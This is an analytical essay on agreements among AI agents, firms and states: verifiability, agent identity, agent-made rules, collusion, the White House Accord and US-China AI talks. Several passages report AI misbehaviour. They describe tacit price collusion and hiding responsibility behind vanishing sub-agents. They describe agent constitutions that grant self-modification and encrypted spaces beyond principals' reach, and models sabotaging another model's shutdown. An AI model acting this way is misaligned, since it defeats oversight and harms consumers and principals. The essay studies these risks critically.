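Finally, strictly enforcing the terms that are easy to measure can reduce compliance with the others. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get less teaching of creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Similarly, if the cluster companies fined each other for every minute of overrun, an agent might end its jobs on time but leave the shared disk full of temporary files. A weaker incentive for punctuality may then work better.

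### Whether harm is easier to check than substance

A promise to do no harm may be no easier to check than a division of resources. Everybody notices if one agent openly kills all of the other's jobs, but covert sabotage can be hard to detect. The next table lists five possible clauses, roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Clause | Kind | What reveals a breach | What can hide a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
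| The first company pays $300 by Friday | Substantive | The payment record | Very little |
| The companies take turns by the hour | Substantive | The cluster's log of jobs | A job that runs under the other company's name |
| Neither agent has permission to change the other's files | Harm avoidance | The access settings | Access through some other program |
| Each company reports a security breach within a day | Partly both | A late report | Silence, which looks the same as having nothing to report |
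| Neither agent damages the other's work | Harm avoidance | Lost or corrupted files | Damage that looks like a hardware fault |

The two clauses that are easiest to check are substantive, and the hardest is a peace clause. A clause seems easier to check when a breach leaves a record that the offender can't alter and that nothing else could have caused. A missed payment leaves a clear record with few innocent explanations, while a corrupted file could be due to the other agent, a stranger or a failing disk.

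Payments are exact only if the records are in the right order. The Airlock records the maximum charge before it sends a payment instruction, because the payment company might charge the account before its confirmation arrives. A spending limit on computing jobs needs a reserve as well, since the jobs cost money until they stop:

bill so far + (cost per minute × minutes needed to stop) ≤ budget

If the budget is $1,000, and jobs cost up to $10 a minute and take up to five minutes to stop, the Airlock has to act before the bill passes $950.

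A ban on leaks is harder to check than a spending limit. In the travel contract, the passport's contents never reach the agent, so the Airlock can control where they go. But if an agent has to read a confidential document and runs on a model hosted by another company, that company receives the text, even when every action the agent takes comes with a valid proof.

Substantive terms can be hard to check too. If the cluster companies trained one system to serve both, they might never know whether it gave their aims the agreed weights. A peace clause becomes easier to check if the parties narrow it, for example by replacing "no damage" with a rule about file permissions, but the narrower clause rules out fewer kinds of harm. States face the same trade-off when they limit one another's AI training.

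When raids are harder to prove, deterring them takes a larger penalty. In the data raids, a firm gains 2 by raiding while the other holds back, so a penalty of just over 2 is enough if the victim can always prove the raid. If it can prove only one raid in four, the penalty has to exceed 8. If accidents also trigger the penalty 5% of the time, it has to exceed 10, and firms that never raid will sometimes incur it.

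### Finding the agent responsible

Proof that damage occurred is of little use if nobody knows which agent caused it. *How to Count AIs* illustrates this with a story set in 2030. A man accepts his AI assistant's offer to speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheaper agents. Three months later, the FBI visits him because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheaper agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

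When agents can be copied, it is hard to decide which ones to distrust after a violation. Suppose one of a hundred identical agents breaks a compact. If other companies distrust all of them, they punish 99 that kept their word, but if they distrust only the offender, the operator still has 99 agents that might do the same thing in the same situation.

An agent can hide its responsibility for a forbidden task by giving the task to a temporary sub-agent that disappears afterwards. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that agents can currently create sub-agents and lasting copies without registering them, and that nobody has to record the legal authority under which each one acts.

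*Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that reputation alone may not discipline an agent if its operator can easily abandon it and escape its bad record by starting again under a new identity. An operator with many identities can also use them to manipulate ratings.

In the data raids, a firm that holds back gets 3 a round. If other firms trust newcomers, a firm that raids and changes its name every round gets 5, minus the cost of the new name. Raiding is therefore more profitable whenever a name costs less than 2. Other firms could respond by raiding every newcomer for its first two rounds. The name-changing firm would then get 1, 1 and 5 in each cycle, an average of about 2.3, so restraint would again be more profitable. But honest newcomers would be raided too. A refundable deposit of more than 2 would deter raiders and burden honest firms less, provided someone could prove the raids.

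#### What identifiers can do

An agent identifier is a label that lets others look up who is behind an agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) attaches them to single instances, such as one chat session, instead of to whole models. The second cluster company could then report the instance that overran its hour.

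According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), OAuth tokens, a common type of login permission, can't connect an agent's dealings with different parties or connect sub-agents to the agent that created them. Agent identifiers could do both, and could also help someone stop one harmful agent without shutting down the rest. But attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and users.

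Unique identifiers aren't enough, either. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours cryptographic identifiers, which keep names unique without a central registry but don't by themselves stop one operator from creating a thousand names. An identifier can support a reputation only if the operator loses something by discarding it, or if it is tied to something lasting, such as the operator's legal identity. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that identity schemes for agents were at an early stage and that it was too soon to say whether they would work at scale.

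*How to Count AIs* distinguishes "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity connects each action to a human principal, which is enough to make a company pay for what its agent did. Thick identity picks out the agents themselves, as lasting units with stable goals. The law would need thick identity to deter agents that act without their principals' knowledge, since penalizing the wrong agent would not deter the one that acted.

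The article's solution is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, and each of its official acts would have to carry a digital certificate that uniquely identified the company. The owners would be easy to trace, which provides thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to develop through competition. AI systems that run an A-corp could lose its money and computing power to a colleague with other goals, so they would have reason to share control only with systems that want the same things, and badly organised A-corps would go bankrupt.

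An A-corp would make a better partner for a compact than an agent on its own, because it would outlast individual models and have something to lose. No one has tested whether competition would produce companies with coherent goals. The article also predicts that too few operators would set up A-corps voluntarily, so the law would have to require them.

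## Rules that groups of agents make, and whom they leave out

Agents that share a cluster for years can't write every rule in advance, since new kinds of jobs and disputes will keep appearing. They can agree on a procedure for making rules later. With a good procedure, they don't have to negotiate each dispute separately, but the procedure also affects who tends to win.

### Agreeing on how to decide

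Suppose a third company joins the cluster. Every month a new dispute comes up in which two companies want one rule and the remaining company wants another. A company gets 3 if its preferred rule applies, 1 if the other rule does, and 0 if there is no agreement.

If each company is equally likely to be in the minority, majority voting gives each an average of about 2.33 a month. All three can accept this in advance, although each will lose about four votes a year. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock similarly argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people who can't predict whether a rule will favour them have less reason to fight over it.

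The argument fails if the companies can predict the results. If the first company always wants something different from the other two, it gets 1 a month under majority voting and they get 3 each. If the companies took turns deciding instead, the first would average about 1.67 a month and the others about 2.33 each. The first company therefore prefers taking turns and the others prefer voting, but all three prefer either procedure to having none, so they again have a bargaining problem, this time over the procedure.

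Small details of a procedure can matter as much as its general form. If votes are proportional to spending and one company pays 60% of the costs, it decides every vote. But if three companies pay 45%, 30% and 25%, any two of them form a majority, so each has as much power as it would with equal votes.

The order of votes can also determine the result. Suppose the companies rank three schedules like this:

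| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | Long jobs first | Hourly turns | Auction |
| Second company | Hourly turns | Auction | Long jobs first |
| Third company | Auction | Long jobs first | Hourly turns |

Two of the three companies prefer running long jobs first to taking hourly turns, two prefer hourly turns to an auction, and two prefer an auction to running long jobs first. If they vote between two schedules and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, as long as everyone votes sincerely. Whoever sets the order of votes can therefore choose the schedule.

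### A fishery where agents write the laws

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested what language-model agents do with the power to make rules. In his experiment, GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each round works like this:

1. The agents choose how much to catch.
2. They discuss possible laws and may propose them as short computer programs.
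3. Software tests each law on a copy of the game. It shows voters a summary and any immediate effects.
4. The agents vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round unless the agents repeal it.

Laws can limit catches, tax agents, share out savings or remove a member. Each agent needs 7 units a round from its catch and savings or it starves, so five agents need 35. The fish left in the lake double each round up to the lake's capacity, so the agents can sustainably catch half the capacity each round.

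The table shows how often the group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. Rehm ran each version 40 times, with eight models.

| Setting | Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | Falls to 65 | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 56 | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, laws raised survival by 22.5 percentage points, but the result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons (*p* = .211). Under duress, early surpluses were just enough to feed everyone if the agents saved them, but laws made no difference to survival. Under fatal scarcity, the 2.5% figure represents a single run out of 40.

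#### Laws that remove members

At its lowest capacity, the lake can feed four agents but not five, so without outside supplies somebody has to leave or starve. The agents saw this and often proposed removing members, but they almost never agreed to it. Under fatal scarcity, they voted on 118 laws to remove named members immediately and passed two. They passed about a third of the laws that limited catches.

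Self-interest explains part of this. Suppose that without a law all five agents will starve, and a lottery to remove one would save the rest. Before the draw, each agent has an 80% chance of surviving, so all five gain from the lottery. After the draw, the loser has nothing to gain from the removal, but the other four still gain, and three votes are enough to pass it. In the experiment, however, agents voted for only 18% of the removals that would have spared them, compared with 6% of those that would have removed them.

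Many of the proposals were also harsh. Of the 118, 91 would have removed at least two members, and only one of these passed. That proposal removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. Among the runs with laws, this was the only one in which nobody starved.

Rehm then tested how the presentation of a law affects the vote. He took a law from one of the games and varied when the removal would happen and whether the ballot named the agent. The table shows how often voters approved it.

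| Removal | Agent to be removed | Ballot names the agent | Ballot doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The voter | 3.8% | 14.0% |
| Immediate | Another agent | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| In a later crisis | The voter | 15.3% | 53.8% |
| In a later crisis | Another agent | 50.6% | 56.1% |

Voters were much more willing to accept a removal when it was delayed. Naming the agent to be removed mattered mainly when that agent was the voter. The voters didn't simply overlook the removal, since in an earlier version of the test about two thirds of those who saw a summary of the delayed law mentioned the removal when they explained their vote. A careful voter could also have used the catches listed on the ballot to work out who was at risk.

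Agents more readily accept a general rule that will harm somebody later than a decision that harms a particular member now, which fits the argument for agreeing on procedures in advance. But an agent that wanted to pass a harsh law could exploit this tendency by writing the law so that the harm came later.

#### Compensation and instructions

Rehm also gave the group a shared reserve of 100 units. Survival under fatal scarcity rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and in ten of the eleven successful runs all five members stayed. Part of the reason is that a well-managed lake can feed four agents even at its lowest capacity, and the fifth needs only 84 units over 12 rounds, less than the reserve holds. The agents still had to pass laws to share out the reserve, but they no longer had to choose a loser. When a rule imposes losses on some members, compensating them may therefore do more to help the group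 agree than further debate about who should lose.

More reasoning also raised survival to 27.5%, but the group removed members in all eleven successful runs. When one agent could enact laws alone, it enacted every removal it proposed, yet survival was still only 15%, so voting was not the only obstacle. Some removals may have come too late to save the fish.

Instructions strongly affected who accepted losses. In a separate test under fatal scarcity, models approved their own removal 34% of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. If operators can write such instructions, each would want its own agent to be selfish and the others to be dutiful. As with flexible and stubborn negotiators, the agents that care most about the group may end up bearing the losses for everyone else.

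### What agents put in a constitution

In *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), AI agents drafted constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each session, six or seven characters, such as an idealist, a libertarian and a pragmatist, proposed clauses, debated them and voted. One language model played every character in a session. Six model families produced 40 constitutions with 627 clauses in total.

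All 40 drafts banned "digital slavery", nearly all protected agents from arbitrary termination, and many guaranteed a minimum of computing power. These are substantive rules, and they met almost no opposition.

But they are weak evidence that agents with different principals would agree, because the characters had nothing to gain or lose and shared a model. Priorities also differed between models. Half of Z-AI's clauses concerned freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12% of GPT-OSS's.

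The procedure had unintended effects on the drafts. The software loaded the characters in alphabetical order by file name, so an expert on digital rights always spoke first. That character supplied 36% of the clauses whose source the researchers could trace, while most of the others supplied around 15% each. A power-seeking character that took part in half of the sessions had no detectable effect on the topics of the constitutions. It voted for everything in two model families and had only one vote in the others.

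The clauses often did not specify who would apply them. Of the 86 clauses on terminating an agent, only 18 said who could do it. In another count, 27 clauses required due process or a similar safeguard without naming anyone to provide it. Agents can easily agree that termination must not be arbitrary if they don't have to say who decides what is arbitrary. Ricaud and Galushko point out that the debate format may have left little room for such details.

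Many of the drafts required an agent's consent before someone restored it to an earlier version, merged it with another agent or rewrote its values, but none addressed whether that consent would bind the resulting agent. This gap matters for any compact, because the same question arises when an agent makes a promise to another party.

Only 13 of the 40 constitutions mentioned humans, and two model families wrote 27 of the 33 clauses that did. The instructions partly explain this, because they described a world that belonged to AI systems, with humans at most as visitors. Most drafts did address something outside the agents' community by banning irreversible environmental harm. But a group that wants its rules to protect people should probably ask for this explicitly.

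### Writing a rule and obeying it

The constitutions show what models will write, but no agent had to follow them. In the fishery experiment, software applied the laws, so it provides little evidence about whether agents would obey a law they could break.

A law can also fail to do what its authors intended. One law in the fishery promised payments to poor members but didn't take the money from the treasury, so the accounts would not have balanced and the software would have cancelled any payment. It passed its test only because nobody was poor enough to qualify at the time. The law that removed four agents promised a fair lottery, but its code ranked members by how long they had been in the game.

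#### Separate powers

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a system that divides power over agents with different owners:

- **Agents make the working rules.** They decide how to divide up a project and set budgets, deadlines and standards.
- **Software carries them out.** The rules are programs on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls.
- **Humans judge disputes.** They can freeze agents and penalize the owners.

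Humans also write the basic rules and the procedure for making new ones. Agents control ordinary legislation but can change neither of these, and the choice of procedure can decide who wins.

A rule can pass only if at least 60% of the agents vote. Each voter ranks all the proposals, and the winner is the one that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons. This prevents anyone from choosing the winner by setting the order of votes. It doesn't resolve the three-way cluster dispute, because each schedule wins one comparison and loses one by the same margin. The tie-breaking rule compares each proposal's worst defeat, so it also leaves a tie.

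Each agent has one vote, so an owner with ten agents has ten votes. Owners must put down a deposit for every agent, which makes extra votes expensive but not impossible. If owners can add agents, a settlement reached by voting may be a modus vivendi that lasts only until somebody has enough votes to replace it.

The April 2026 paper describes planned experiments with 50 to 1,000 agents but reports no results from them. One will compare compliance under rules that software enforces with compliance under rules that appear only in prompts. This should show whether enforcement works, but not whether agents are more willing to obey rules they made themselves.

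People seem more willing to follow rules they have chosen. Ruan and Zhang cite experiments by the political economist Elinor Ostrom and others in which people complied more with such rules than with identical rules imposed on them. They also cite a version with language models. Agents used a shared resource with full efficiency when they could make agreements and punish violations, but failed when they could only talk, so for these models at least, agreeing on a rule wasn't enough to make them keep it.

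#### Rules that nobody wrote

Groups can also follow rules without agreeing to them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put language-model agents in groups of 24 and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent chose one of ten letters, gained points if its partner chose the same one and lost points otherwise. The agents remembered only their last five encounters, and the prompt didn't tell them they belonged to a group.

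With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus. No agent had a reason to depart from an established convention, so it needed no enforcement.

Interactions between agents sometimes biased which convention they adopted. In tests with two letters, agents began with no preference, but interacting made the group more likely to settle on one letter. After a single successful match, an agent almost always repeated the letter. Later, it responded differently to similar histories depending on which letter had succeeded. An operator that tested only individual agents would have missed this bias.

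No agent in this experiment had a stake in which letter won. On the cluster, rule A (long jobs first) and rule B (turns by the hour) could also become conventions, but the companies would care a great deal which one did. A company might end up following an unfavourable rule that nobody had proposed or defended.

When Ashery and colleagues added enough agents that always used the alternative letter, the rest of the group switched to it, even though the added agents were a minority. The size of the minority needed depended on the model and on which letter the group already used. An operator might therefore be able to shift a convention in its favour by adding enough copies of its agent that always follow the convention it prefers.

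### Compacts that harm outsiders

Tewolde and colleagues caution that more cooperation isn't always safer, because a rule can benefit every party that agrees to it and still harm other people.

Suppose two shops use agents to set the price of an identical item that costs each shop $10. Every day, 100 shoppers each buy one from the cheaper shop, or split evenly between the shops if the prices are equal. Nobody will pay more than $16. If competition brings the price down to $11, each shop makes $50 a day. If both charge $16, each makes $300. The higher price earns the two shops an extra $500 a day in total, all of it paid by the shoppers.

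For the shops, keeping the price high is a prisoner's dilemma, and repetition can sustain the high price just as it sustains a truce. An agent that cuts its price to $15 takes all the customers and makes $500 that day, but the price then falls to $11 for good. Keeping the price high is more profitable if, after each day of trading, the chance of another is more than about 44%.

Agents can collude without discussing it. Lee and colleagues cite research in which language-model agents in competitive markets colluded tacitly and divided markets among themselves without being told to. A ban on explicit agreements wouldn't cover this conduct if each agent had only learned that price cuts lead to retaliation.

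A public penalty can make collusion unprofitable, but as with the data raids, it has to be larger when violations are harder to prove. Each shop gains $250 a day from the high price, so if an authority detects the collusion on one day in ten, the fine has to exceed $2,500. But two shops may also charge the same price because their costs have risen, so the authority needs a way to tell whether shops are colluding or just responding similarly to the same conditions.

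AgentCity would face this difficulty with votes. It flags agents that rank proposals in suspiciously similar ways, and Ruan and Zhang expect it to detect five agents that submit identical rankings. They accept that smaller groups, or groups that coordinate only on important votes, might escape detection. Their calculation assumes that honest agents rank proposals independently. Copies of one model might give very similar rankings without colluding, so the test could flag innocent agents.

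Outsiders could in principle join the compact. If the shoppers' agents took part, a price of $16 would no longer benefit everyone, and the two sides would have to bargain over it. But each shopper would save at most a few dollars, which may not justify the trouble of negotiating. A public authority can act for all the shoppers at once, which is a good reason to have outside rules about what agents may agree to.

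### Whether agents can bind their principals

A principal may know as little as an outsider about the terms its agent accepts. This alone doesn't make the terms invalid. In many legal systems, an employee who buys stock for a supermarket can bind the company to contracts its directors never read, as long as the employee acts within the authority the company has given. With AI agents, the harder question is what their principals have authorized them to do.

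UNCITRAL's model law can attribute an agent's unexpected action to the person who uses the agent. This protects the other party to an agreement, but it doesn't mean that the agent's user would have accepted the terms.

A promise not to attack is usually the easiest to justify without asking the principal, since most principals would want it. Even then, the agent may be giving up something valuable, because a company with a strong threat can get worse terms after a truce, as happened in the cluster example. To agree to a substantive rule, the agent needs to know much more about what its principal wants, because another acceptable rule might serve the principal better.

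Agreeing to a procedure requires the broadest authority, because if an agent accepts majority voting, its principal may later have to follow a rule the agent voted against. The principal can limit this risk by capping the cost of any rule, setting an end date or keeping the right to leave. The right to leave helps most if the principal can run its jobs elsewhere.

AgentCity assigns responsibility by linking every agent to a human owner. Any tool or sub-agent an agent creates has the same owner, who can lose a deposit if it misbehaves. Ruan and Zhang argue that this gives owners a reason to control their agents, and that the group will behave well if most owners are reasonable. Even if this works, it protects outvoted owners only as far as the majority considers their interests. It also barely addresses people who own no agents.

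Agents might also make rules that weaken their principals' control. Of the 49 constitutional clauses about agents modifying themselves, 41 made self-modification a right, and a few drafts extended that right to goals or values. Another clause gave each agent an encrypted space that only it could open. A principal would have little reason to authorize either rule. The other parties to a compact should worry too, because they need to check what an agent is running and to know that it will keep its promises even if its goals change.

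There is some evidence that agents will side with one another. Rehm cites research in which models sabotaged an operator's attempt to shut down another model, though they gained nothing material by it.

Requiring principals to approve important terms would help, but only if they can see what they are approving. A principal that read only the description of the fishery's removal law would have thought it was approving a lottery, when the actual rule was about seniority. For terms written as code, the principal's agent could run the rule on several scenarios, including bad ones, and report who would lose in each.

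## Compacts among companies and states

Companies and states can negotiate for months, employ inspectors and be held responsible for breaches, but they have signed few terms on AI that go far beyond avoiding harm. The table places their arrangements, and some proposals, on the scale from a truce to a merged goal.

| Arrangement | Step on the scale | What it binds | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
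|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (signed) | No attack, plus a loose procedure for standards | Each company's safety controls | The company and an auditor | None in the text |
| Joint slowdown by AI companies (proposed) | Division of a resource: the lead | When each company trains or releases models | Perhaps evaluators inside each company | Undecided |
| US-China incident channel (announced) | Notice of incidents | Each government's warnings to the other | Nobody so far | None stated |
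| US-China understanding on military AI (spoken) | No attack, loosely | Human involvement in major operations | Nobody so far | None stated |
| Threat of mutual sabotage (unsigned) | No bid for dominance | The most ambitious AI projects | Intelligence services | Sabotage |
| Agreement to punish defection (proposed) | Depends on the rules it supports | Whatever those rules cover | A future AI system | More than the gain |
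| Limit on training (proposed) | Division of a resource: computing power | Large training runs | Inspectors and devices | Whatever the treaty sets |
| Jointly built enforcer (fictional) | Merged goal | Both countries' AI systems | The enforcer | Whatever the enforcer imposes |

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his administration's preferred term for AI. The companies are Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text, in which each company promises four layers of control:

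1. **Internal controls** monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models don't hack into systems.
2. **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** assesses the controls too.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and oversees the repairs.

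The promise about hacking resembles a peace clause, though it protects everyone with a computer, not just the other signatories. The Accord neither limits what a company may train nor divides anything among the companies. The companies also agree to meet to set safety standards. These meetings could become a procedure for making further rules, but the Accord includes no method for settling disagreements.

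The Accord provides for no legal coercion or sanctions, as Il Foglio's *Trump and the agreement on a 'spontaneous' AI border order* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding". The Israeli news site Ynet reports that the government can still use its enforcement powers, which predate the Accord, against violations.

The checks are also loose. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord sets up neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, so two companies could pass their audits after very different tests. Il Foglio doubts that auditors will be independent, because several employees of evaluation bodies came from the companies they would assess. Ynet reports that the companies are also supposed to develop ways to test and rate one another. Rivals would have a strong motive to find each other's faults, but also to exaggerate them or to trade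 lenient ratings.

In the science magazine Nautilus, the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objects that the Accord lets companies define safety on their own terms and sets no consequences for breaches. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, notes that it leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. The psychologist Gary Marcus reads it as an agreement to avoid regulation and give the public no voice. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended it as a significant step because the leaders of every major American lab had committed to several layers of review. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned that the United States could lose its advantage over China if it regulated too much.

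Whether a promise without penalties can work depends on why companies would skimp on safety. Suppose each company gets a payoff of 3 when all of them run strict audits. If a company that skimps alone gets 2 because customers leave it, no company has reason to skimp while the others comply. A public signature can then help by reassuring each company that the others will comply. If the company that skimps alone instead gets 5 because it releases its models sooner, it still has reason to skimp after signing. The Accord suits the first case much better, but the companies' own talk of a race suggests they are in the second.

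### Agreeing to slow down

The Accord also does not cover the pace of development, which several of its signatories had been discussing two weeks earlier. According to Nautilus, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in mid-September that companies needed to slow the development of new models until safeguards could catch up. He thought regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective way to do this, with outside audits and evaluators permanently based inside each company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and committed to hosting such evaluators, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, wrote that "Dario is right."

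US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says AI labs are responsible for what their agents do and can slow down at any time, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Each lab can do so, but one that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to the others, which explains the wish to slow down together.

The terms of a joint slowdown affect who leads, even if its purpose is to avoid harm. Suppose one company will be able to train a risky new kind of model in March, and its rival in September. If each promises to wait six months from the day it could start, the first company keeps its lead, but if both promise to wait until September, the lead disappears. Both companies may prefer either promise to a race without safeguards, but they will rank the two differently, so they have a bargaining problem.

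Competition law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit output. An agreement to delay better models could look much like the two shops' agreement to keep their price at $16, since customers would get better products later than they would under competition.

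Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competing on price before a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be relying on a similar argument.

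AI companies would face less antitrust risk if they agreed on common tests and shared information about hazards, which courts usually judge by their overall effect on competition. Agreeing on dates or ceilings on capability is riskier. Congress could exempt a slowdown from antitrust law, or a regulator could impose the same limit on every company, which would make an agreement unnecessary. The Defense Production Act also gives companies an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. European law has occasionally been flexible too. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because the benefits outweighed the loss of choice.

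The companies can probably agree with little legal help on how to test models, but they need the government's help to agree on when to build them. The government's main worry about a slowdown is China.

### The US-China channel and dialogue

China and the United States held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they discussed AI within their regular trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that both governments described the outcome similarly, except that the American side preferred the term "super intelligence".

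The channel is meant for cases such as an American company's agent accidentally breaking into Chinese infrastructure. China might mistake this for a deliberate attack. Neither side wants that misunderstanding, so preventing it is close to what Stein calls a common aversion. The governments could still disagree about what to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that each would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The country with more incidents to report, or more secrets to protect, would presumably want a higher threshold.

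A warning also has to be believable. Suppose that after an intrusion, China thinks there is a 30% chance it was an attack. If it was an accident, an honest American government would always say so. If an attacker would also claim it was an accident 90% of the time, the message lowers China's estimate only to about 28%. If China could check the claim well enough that an attacker would risk it only 10% of the time, the estimate would fall to about 4%. The agent's logs might let China check the claim, but they could also reveal what the model can do. A warning sent before the other side has noticed anything is more convincing, since an attacker would rarely send one.

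The channel was still mostly a plan in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. Bessent expected the November talks to also cover methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. By Bessent's account, the main result on AI was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI system should carry out a major military action autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appeared in no written statement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry said only that the countries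 should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, without mentioning limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether a person could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. The difference is large in practice, and a country with faster military AI would have more to lose under the stricter reading.

The dialogue was due to take place on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, so the presidents reached their understanding before the session that was supposed to work out the details. Xi and President Biden had already reached a similar understanding on nuclear weapons in 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use them.

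Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship between the two countries could accommodate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter *Sinocism*, doubts that politics will allow much, but used an AI model to help draft a plan for a permanent dialogue. The plan covers only risks that threaten both countries, such as accidental nuclear escalation and engineered pathogens, and deliberately leaves technological competition alone. Its premise is that rivals can cooperate on these risks without sharing a political system or a philosophy of regulation.

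That assumption seems right for warnings. It is less plausible for measures that restrict what each country may build, because a restriction that reduces a shared risk can also reduce one country's lead.

### Deterrence without signatures

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states may restrain one another's most dangerous AI projects without any treaty. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument runs roughly as follows:

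1. A state that alone acquired vastly superior AI might be able to dominate its rivals. If it lost control of the system, they could suffer as well.
2. Its rivals therefore have reason to treat an attempt to build one as a threat to their survival.
3. They can disable such a project more easily than they can build their own. They might corrupt a training run, attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.
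4. A state that expects this has little reason to make the attempt.

This resembles Buchanan's two islanders before they disarm. Nobody has agreed to anything, but each party can predict what will happen if it tries to take more. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to stabilise the situation by clarifying how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities and making their projects more transparent to one another.

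Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the data raids, so that each state gets 3 if neither seeks dominance, and a bidder gets 5 if it succeeds and 1 if its rivals stop it. The threat to stop a bid then makes it unprofitable if rivals would succeed more than half of the time. But dominance might be worth far more than 5. If it is worth 20, rivals would have to stop over 89% of bids.

Critics doubt that states could do this. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states may be unable to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. Satellites can find a large data centre but not a better algorithm. A state could therefore miss a real bid or attack a harmless project. Attacking harmless projects also weakens deterrence, because a state that expects to be attacked anyway has less reason to hold back.

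Another objection, which Wildeford and Delaney (2025) raise in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, is that the threshold is unclear. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI systems improve gradually, and it is hard to say which improvement amounts to a bid for dominance. A defender can reply that vagueness sometimes strengthens deterrence, since a cautious state will stay well away from a line it can't see, though a state that is falling behind may be less cautious.

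Sabotage may also be a weak deterrent. Nuclear retaliation would destroy the attacker's society, but sabotaging a training run might delay a state by only a few months, after which it could try again in a hidden or better protected place. Bombing the data centre would cause a longer delay but could start a war between nuclear powers, so a threat to bomb it may not be credible.

Even if deterrence works, it does not settle who may build what below the threshold. Where to set the threshold is also a substantive question, because the leading state will want it higher than its rivals do. The restraint would last only while each side could still hurt the other, like the modus vivendi that Rawls describes.

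### An agreement only to punish defection

David Manheim, who works on AI policy, worries that any treaty against carelessly building artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be vulnerable to cheating, because the cheater might gain so much. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (2026), he proposes adding a different threat, a broad public agreement that anyone who breaks such a treaty should lose more than they gained.

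The ASI that the cheater builds would do the punishing. If the ASI shares human values, it will understand treachery. It will also probably know about the agreement, since a widely discussed text is hard to keep out of training data. It could therefore refuse to reward its makers, or punish them. If the ASI doesn't care about treachery, it isn't trustworthy, and its makers were foolish to build it. Manheim argues that both possibilities make cheating look less attractive.

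The proposal needs neither new inspectors nor unanimity, and endorsing it requires giving up almost nothing. But if the penalty exceeds the gain from a violation by only 20%, a state must be more than 83% sure of receiving it to be deterred.

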